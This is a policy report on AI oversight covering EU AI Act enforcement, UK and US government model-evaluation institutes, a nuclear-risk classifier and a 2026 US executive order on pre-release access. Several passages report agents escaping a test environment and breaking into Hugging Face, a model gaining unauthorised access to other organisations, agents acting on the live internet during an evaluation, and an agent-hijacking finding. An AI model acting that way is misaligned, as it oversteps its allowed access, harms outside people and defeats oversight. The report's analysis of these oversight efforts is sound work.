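Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice supplies that detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The AI Office chose them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert jointly chaired the group on transparency and copyright. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names the nine people who drafted the chapter on safety and security. Its three chairs were Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria, Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford.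 Two of the vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had helped set up the UK AI Security Institute, so the drafters had some experience of testing models for a government.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including developers, companies that use their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing. Member states followed the work through their board, and the European Parliament invited the chairs to discuss it in December 2024. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, because the code was mainly for them. The workshops were a sensible way to find out what a laboratory can do, but they also gave the companies an extra chance to influence each draft.

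The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months later than planned. One serious dispute was over which risks developers had to assess. In March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). They argued that the drafters had confused the question of whether the heavier duties apply with the question of which risks those duties cover. A model's capabilities help to decide whether the duties apply, but once they do, the developer must look for every kind of systemic risk the Act covers, including election manipulation and discrimination.

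The negotiators seem to have won at least part of this argument. MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) reports that Brando Benifei, who had signed the letter, and fellow MEP Michael McNamara accepted the final code as a "compromise that retains core protections", despite intense lobbying. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address. The others were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

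### Who signed

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. In September 2026 the European Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 companies, including Anthropic. It also showed that Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list did not include the large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

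Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Act still applies to Meta, and a developer that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

Signing has practical advantages. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face less scrutiny. Meta's refusal shows that companies can decline to sign, so the US administration overstated its case when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to do so. But a company that declines has to do more to prove that it complies, and it may face larger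 fines.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents developers of general-purpose models and 29 August was a Saturday.

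The office headed its letters "Simple request for information". Mondaq notes that companies need not answer a simple request about certain other AI systems, but Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues.

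The Arabic news site Arab48, in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), instead says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more reliable on this point. Arab48 adds that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October. A request does not establish that a company broke the law. If the replies are insufficient, the office can begin an evaluation.

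In October Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, names the two companies as recipients and links the requests to incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient.

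Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows. However, that exception does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development. If the narrow reading of the Act prevails, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model inside the EU without having to report the incident to the AI Office under the Act.

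### Why national security is outside the Act

Article 2 excludes AI systems that organisations, including private companies, sell or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not affect the member states' powers over national security. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, that security agencies have particular operational needs, and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

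Member states also wanted to reverse the effect of a 2020 Court of Justice ruling, according to Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The court had ruled that governments could rely on national security to escape EU law only for purely governmental activities. EU law still applied if a government required a private company, such as an internet provider, to help. In 2021 member states tried to add a broader exclusion, covering private companies too, to a proposed privacy regulation. They then got almost the same wording into the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou argues that this wording conflicts with the court's case law, so the judges may yet narrow it.

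Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover border control and other work that is not national security. The word "exclusively" limits how far they can do this. If a developer sells a model to the public and to an army, the public version remains under the Act, although the army's own use does not. To avoid the Act entirely, the developer would have to build a separate system for security customers, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that this would be profitable. The AI Office can therefore examine whether a publicly available model helps people to build weapons, but it has no authority over how a national army uses the same model.

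### Police under the Act

Ordinary policing counts as public security rather than national security, so police must obey the Act when they use AI. The best example is live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a database of people the police are looking for. The European Parliament voted for a total ban, but national governments wanted room for police use, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The final text bans police from using it in public places, with three exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists them:

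- a search for a missing person or for a specific victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- the prevention of a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a genuine terrorist threat;
- the search for a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police looking for an abducted child may scan faces at a railway station only if their country has passed a law allowing this kind of search. They must first have assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, registered it in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must approve the search in advance. If there is no time for that, the police may start the search and request approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm any match before anyone acts on it. The police must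 also report each use to two national authorities, one responsible for AI products and one for data protection.

The ban covers only live identification by or for the police. It does not cover a shop that scans customers' faces for its own purposes, or police who search recorded footage later. Both uses fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which now take effect in December 2027. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

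### Can a civilian office judge weapons and cyber risks?

The AI Office has to decide whether developers have dealt properly with the risks of nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. The people who know most about those threats work for national governments, and the articles on the Commission's powers do not oblige them to help. The office may therefore fail to recognise a danger it is supposed to regulate.

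For nuclear weapons this is a serious problem, because testers need classified knowledge of the kind Anthropic sought from the US Energy Department. Such knowledge matters less for cyberattacks. A skilled civilian can set up a practice network and see whether an agent breaks in, although a security agency would know better which weaknesses hostile states are looking for. Biological risks are in between, since many of the experts work at universities.

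The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the office's lead scientific adviser. The panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know things about a model that no outside test would reveal. These arrangements answer the critic well on software but less well on weapons.

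Defenders of the European approach can reply that independence and published rules matter more than secret knowledge. Anyone can read the EU's computing threshold, the duties it places on developers and its code of practice, and a developer can challenge a fine in court. The public and most developers cannot examine a classified threshold. A civilian regulator also has no intelligence interest in keeping a software flaw secret and no military interest in using the model it is testing.

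The office's independence is limited, however. It is part of the Commission, a political body that wants Europe to rely less on American technology, and the companies the office supervises are mostly American. The rules are public, but the Act keeps developers' submissions confidential, so outsiders cannot see most of the evidence.

The defenders are right that the state should use published criteria to decide whether a company broke the law. A fine has to survive in court, and judges can test published criteria much more easily than secret ones. But clear rules do not help an evaluator recognise a workable bomb design. The Commission could borrow security-cleared experts for particular evaluations and still make the final decision itself. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, would be the obvious country to ask.

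## Technical expertise in government: the UK and US evaluation institutes

Britain and the United States began building technical expertise in government before the EU did. In 2023 each hired machine-learning researchers into a small civilian body, with colleagues in the security agencies to consult. These bodies are now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unlike the European Commission, neither can fine a developer or order a recall. They test models that developers agree to share, and they publish some of the results.

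### Founding and renaming

UK AISI began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government launched in 2023 with £100 million. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The same week, the US Commerce Department announced an institute of the same name within its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

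Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute in February and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or free speech. There was more continuity in its research. In March it published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, both of which had been among its main concerns before the renaming.

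Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, re-established the American institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new purpose. He wanted it to study demonstrable risks, assess foreign competitors' models and resist burdensome regulation abroad. He also made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, so the people who test a company's models now also handle its relations with the government. By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

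### Money, staff and legal basis

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | About £66 million in 2025 | $10 million |
| Top pay for technical staff | About £145,000 in 2025 | Just under $200,000, the usual federal limit |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Decision of the commerce secretary |
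| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The American institute's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story published in La Nación in November 2026. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

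The British institute can pay well above normal civil service rates by adding a technical skills allowance to the basic salary. Leading developers still offer experienced researchers several times as much as either government. Both institutes therefore depend on people who will accept less money for a while, perhaps because they want to work on public safety or see several companies' unreleased models.

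No statute protects either institute. Ministers created them by announcement, and a later minister could abolish them the same way. Staff at the US institute had reason to fear this in February 2025. *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that their first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month, when the institute's direction under Trump was unclear. Fortune (2025) found that most of the staff were still on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal agencies, just as the administration was preparing to dismiss probationary workers. The institute survived, but a researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job to join it would have noticed the risk.

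### Britain's links to the intelligence services and the police

UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend themselves against cyber attacks. The centre's staff know how hostile states and criminals attack real networks, which complements the institute's knowledge of what models can do. The two have published joint advice on how defenders can use frontier AI and prepare for attacks that involve it. The institute also has ties to the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

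When Kyle renamed the institute, he also announced a criminal misuse team, which the institute runs jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and domestic security. The team studies how criminals could use AI for fraud, cybercrime and the production of child sexual abuse images. Police usually learn about a new method from its victims, whereas a research team can test a model before criminals adopt it and tell the Home Office which crimes are likely to become easier to commit.

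Some of this research requires a change in the law as well as technical skill. Making a child sexual abuse image is a crime, so a tester who checks whether a model will produce one risks committing the offence. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers do these checks lawfully. These testers could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images.

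### How an evaluation works

An evaluation begins with an access agreement. CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow testing before and after a model's release, joint research and work in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It is hard to know how much work that represents, since an evaluation may cover one ability or several.

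Next, the developer provides the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary version should refuse to plan a cyberattack. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but testers also need to know what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights.

CAISI can bring in specialists from other parts of the government. It runs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies who give regular feedback on the evaluations.

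UK AISI tested the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Some tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

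These exercises test individual skills, but a real attacker must combine many of them, so the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack. The model then works alone until it succeeds or has used 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

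Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The difference in average steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger, because failed attempts also contribute to the average. The institute has since released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test until the result is precise enough.

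The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

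The results were soon out of date. About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder reports that the institute was by then building harder simulations with active defences. Without them, it would soon have been unable to tell the best models apart.

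After the tests, the institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to change. In September 2025, OpenAI described one such case, in which CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent had about a 50% chance of taking over the computer it was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

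The developer was free to do nothing, and neither institute could have stopped it from releasing the product. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations when UK AISI published its test results, so the results supported a decision the company had made on its own.

### What the public gets from a test without legal force

Government testing can help people judge whether to believe a developer, even when the government cannot stop a release. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as a model with alarming abilities, but companies may exaggerate a product's power as well as play down its dangers. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, UK AISI had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models on equal terms. Few organisations outside the developers could have done that within days of the announcement.

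Tests also show defenders how much time they have. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the model's release date and says Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to TechInformed, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best openly available model of the previous month had reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5.

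Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had averaged 16 steps. If the institutes ran the tests in the same way, anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July could have an ability that a leading American company's model had five months earlier. That supports Egan and colleagues' case for early testing, but it also means defenders may have little time, and a hospital that replaces its computers every few years cannot do much in five months.

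### Secret knowledge and the nuclear classifier

Testing for nuclear dangers requires secret knowledge, whereas The Last Ones could be built largely with public knowledge. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) found one way to use secret knowledge without disclosing it.

Government specialists spent more than a year questioning Anthropic's models about nuclear matters. They and the company then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into dangerous and harmless ones. Filtering by keyword would not have been enough, because a student of reactor physics, a doctor and a bomb-maker may all ask about enrichment. The NNSA could not give Anthropic its classified knowledge, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its customers' private conversations. So the specialists wrote a list of warning signs they were allowed to share. Anthropic used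 the list to build the classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented conversations.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had sorted about 96 percent of test conversations correctly, catching 94.8 percent of the dangerous ones and raising no false alarms. In real use it did raise false alarms, for example when people discussed news about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic added a check that looked at groups of related conversations.

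The test results are encouraging, but the company reported them itself and the conversations were artificial. About one dangerous conversation in 20 escaped notice, and somebody designing a weapon would need many. If each had an independent 5.2 percent chance of escaping notice, three in a row would do so about once in 7,000 times. The real risk is higher because somebody who finds wording that works will use it again.

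Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. But the approach protects only models that stay on a developer's computers, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without a classifier.

### CAISI's leadership and independence

The Commerce Department has struggled to keep anyone in charge of CAISI. In April 2026 it appointed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, and removed him after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) includes a milder account from a Commerce Department official, who said the department chose somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities. The Post's explanation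 is more convincing because the Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time and the department gave no other clear reason.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while continuing to run NIST, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI had removed the details of its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website.

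The White House has meanwhile taken more control of CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

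Critics fear that political staff will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others expect a centre closer to the president to get more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official gave The Information another reason, poor coordination with the Commerce Department. All of these could be true. UK AISI is also part of a government department and answers to a minister, so being inside the executive does not by itself make a tester unreliable. Outsiders are more likely to notice political interference if the tester regularly publishes its methods and results.

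CAISI still publishes some of its work. The publications listed by NIST include an assessment of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August, and incident-response guidance issued under the centre's newest name. The Associated Press goes too far in reporting that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, though it also reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's safety reports had suddenly stopped appearing.

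However, every model named on the list since June 2025 is Chinese. Before the renaming, the American and British institutes published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model. CAISI now publishes detailed assessments of Chinese models, while most of what it learns about individual American models stays within the government and the companies. Some secrecy is reasonable for unreleased products and unfixed flaws, but it is harder to justify for a model that anyone can already buy.

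### When the tester loses control

UK AISI has had fewer political problems but a serious technical failure. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute describes these actions as sustained and directed at real people and organisations.

To its credit, the institute disclosed the incident itself and said it was taking action. But a government body set up to find dangerous behaviour had exposed the public to some of it. In a cyber evaluation, testers tell the model to break into systems, and it may have no safeguards. If the barrier around the test fails, people outside depend on whoever is monitoring the agents to protect them.

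Testers need to check the steps an agent takes as well as its final score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake in the process, which only somebody who examines every step will find. An agent can take thousands of steps in a long cyber test, so the tester needs software that raises an alarm while the test is running. CAISI's guidance on incidents covers both training and evaluation, so government testers could apply it to their own work.

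### What agencies and police lack

CAISI and UK AISI have machine-learning skills, but most government work on AI security happens elsewhere. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, published in June 2026 by Horizon, which runs the congressional fellowships, finds plenty of cyber talent at the NSA. The Energy Department's laboratories have weapons scientists, supercomputers and classified facilities.

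The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is in a much worse position. It was already short of a third of its staff and on its third acting director when the June 2026 order gave it new work. It has to issue binding instructions on the defence of civilian federal systems, help agencies and infrastructure operators obtain security tools, and help design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Its remaining staff know how to defend networks, but there are too few of them even for the work the agency already had.

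The Treasury Department knows the financial system well but had done little work on AI policy before Mythos. The order put it in charge of a clearinghouse where companies and officials will look for software flaws and decide which repairs to distribute first. Horizon could find limited public information about which Treasury offices would do this work or whether they had enough people. The order also had Treasury help lead the cyber test, while CAISI, which had run dozens of evaluations, was only to be consulted. OpenAI was among those who argued that a civilian agency should do the testing.

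The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the main federal agency for investigating computer intrusions. The Justice Department's inspector general finds in *Safeguarding National Security* that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) are in the early stages of adopting AI. The FBI has published an AI policy, set up an ethics council and begun to list its uses of AI. The DEA's intelligence office relies on another agency's AI tool. Both the FBI and the DEA have trouble hiring and keeping technical staff, lack money and need to modernise their data storage.

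The inspector general examined how the agencies use AI rather than whether they can investigate crimes that involve it. But both depend on some of the same people, so an agency that cannot keep engineers to run its own AI tools will probably also struggle to analyse a suspect's.

In 2026, an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. To find out why, a detective would have to identify the model and the person who started it, ask the developer to preserve its records before they were deleted, and work out whether somebody told the agent to send the tip. Records of the agent's instructions, messages and use of other software may be on computers belonging to three companies. Detectives know how to obtain and protect evidence, but few have been trained to interpret these records.

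Researchers at an evaluation institute can explain what an agent did and perhaps reproduce it, but they cannot obtain a warrant or compel a witness to answer. They may also change a system while studying it and spoil it as evidence. Joint work, such as that of Britain's criminal misuse team, is probably better than trying to train every detective as an AI researcher.

### Hiring schemes

The US government has tried several ways to bring in experts quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, launched Tech Force in 2025 to place technologists in agencies for a limited time. It planned a first intake of about 1,000 people, and the June 2026 order directed the office to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the scheme. CISA, which had roughly 3,300 employees at the start of 2025, has since lost about 1,000 people, roughly as many as the first intake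 was supposed to bring to the whole government.

The same office is creating the reserve of outside AI experts that Trump's June memorandum ordered. The experts will go through vetting in advance, which matters because a security clearance can take months and an emergency may last days. A reserve can supply specialists whom no agency could keep busy all year, such as an expert in the theft of model weights. But a permanent official has to recognise the problem and know whom to call, so a reserve is least useful to an agency that has lost its experienced staff.

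Fellowships offer a third route. Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026 to move experienced technical and policy specialists into federal offices faster than normal hiring allows. Horizon has an interest in describing the shortage as urgent, but the inspector general independently found similar hiring problems. CAISI also offers guest positions for researchers and works with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

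These schemes suit people who would never accept a permanent government job, and they bring in recent knowledge, which becomes outdated quickly in this field. But fellows and Tech Force members leave just as they have learned how their agency works. Britain's approach of paying specialists more and employing them in one place seems better for work that must continue for years, such as running the same tests on each new model. It is expensive, and a British minister has to keep defending salaries far above those of most civil servants.

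### When the experts come from developers

Most people who know how to test frontier models learned at least part of that skill at a company that builds them. UK AISI has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people may own shares in their former employer, have friends there or hope to return, and any of these could make them more lenient towards it, while somebody who left after an argument might be too harsh.

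Removing Burns was a crude way to deal with this. Having once worked for a company is a much weaker interest than owning part of it, yet the administration was more relaxed about investors. Trump's first two senior AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists whose experience was in technology investment rather than testing models. If former employees of developers can't run CAISI, the government also loses many of the people who could tell when a developer was misleading it.

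US law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or exemption. An institute can go further and bar new staff from working on their former employer's models for a year or two. This is easier for UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, than for a centre with a budget for perhaps 40. If only three people at CAISI could run an advanced cyber test and two of them came from the same company, the third would have to test that company's models alone.

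Hiring only from universities would not make the institutes independent either, because they would still rely on developers for access. A company that dislikes a report can delay the institute's access to its next model or provide a less useful version. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want a competent government tester, or it may prefer a friendly one to a regulator with the power to stop a release. The public could judge more easily whether CAISI is a competent tester or a friendly one if it published critical findings about American models as readily as it does about Chinese ones.

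## The June 2026 US executive order and the National Security Agency

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its latest testing agreements, President Trump issued an executive order that lets the NSA's director decide which AI models the government most wants to examine before release. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office, and the new order begins by promising not to stifle AI companies with burdensome regulation. His administration turned to an intelligence agency because officials had come to see the most advanced models mainly as a hacking threat, which the NSA could study without becoming a regulator.

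### The official reaction to Mythos

Officials began to change their minds in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar model. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, quotes the subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Ogles, as saying that roughly 50 large companies received access.

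Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed governments, banks and utility companies within weeks. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the model's capabilities. In the last week of April the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, discussed the danger with technology and cybersecurity companies, and separately with technology trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. The idea of giving the defence establishment a role in testing therefore predated the order by about a month.

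Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, later called this period "the Mythos moment". In MeriTalk's *Cairncross*, he says AI often exposes security problems that have gone unaddressed for decades, rather than creating new ones. If he is right, the urgent task is to repair old systems, and the government needs early access to a model mainly to learn what to repair first.

### From 90 days to 30

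Earlier drafts went further than the order Trump signed. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the order, which was mandatory in an early, unsigned draft, Tom's Hardware reports. Trump was due to sign a later draft on 21 May, which would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. He rejected it hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House had already invited leading AI executives to the signing.

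Trump signed the final version in private 12 days later, with the maximum access period reduced to 30 days. BGR calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. Both descriptions could be fair if the access period was the main change. That change mattered a great deal to developers because, if Guariglia is right that a model stays at the frontier for only a couple of months, a 90-day wait could use up all of that time.

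The order also settled a contest inside the administration. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the order as a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to set up the new process: the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They only had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body.

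The departments had to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking and other cyber tasks, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other Pentagon representatives, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Cairncross, but nobody from the Commerce Department.

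The order is not quite clear about what the director determines. Its wording, read strictly, refers to the threshold, but someone must also decide whether a particular model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both jobs, which is probably what the White House intended.

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help somebody make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Biden's 2024 memorandum was broader.

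The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Through it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

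The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, who get it early, so officials could have it well before the public does. News reports often wrongly describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch.

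The last clause of Section 3 rules out using the section to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause does not limit what the government can do under other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

### An imaginary model goes through the process

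Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to trusted partners on 3 March 2027 and to the public on 14 April. The order sets only the 30-day maximum, so these dates are invented.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the developer may decline to do |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer's own tests show that Heron can break into practice networks. The developer can ask the government whether the model is covered. | Ask, or provide the model for the classified benchmark |
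| 25 January | The NSA's director determines that Heron is a covered frontier model. | Nothing at this step, but the finding does not oblige the developer to go on |
| 1 February | The government can start using its 30 days. | Give access, allow the full 30 days, or accept the proposed terms |
| 15 February | Officials and the developer discuss which banks, power companies and software makers should get Heron early. | Discuss the list, or add or remove a partner at the government's request |
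| 3 March | The chosen partners receive Heron. | Postpone this step if officials want more time |
| 14 April | The developer releases Heron to the public. | Delay the release, limit the customers or add safeguards |

If NSA testers saw Heron take control of a device that many waterworks use on 22 February, they could tell the developer, and the device's manufacturer could start on a repair seven weeks before the model's public release. If the developer had declined in January, the NSA might not have seen Heron until the developer's partners or the public did. Even after a warning, the developer could release Heron on schedule without breaching the order.

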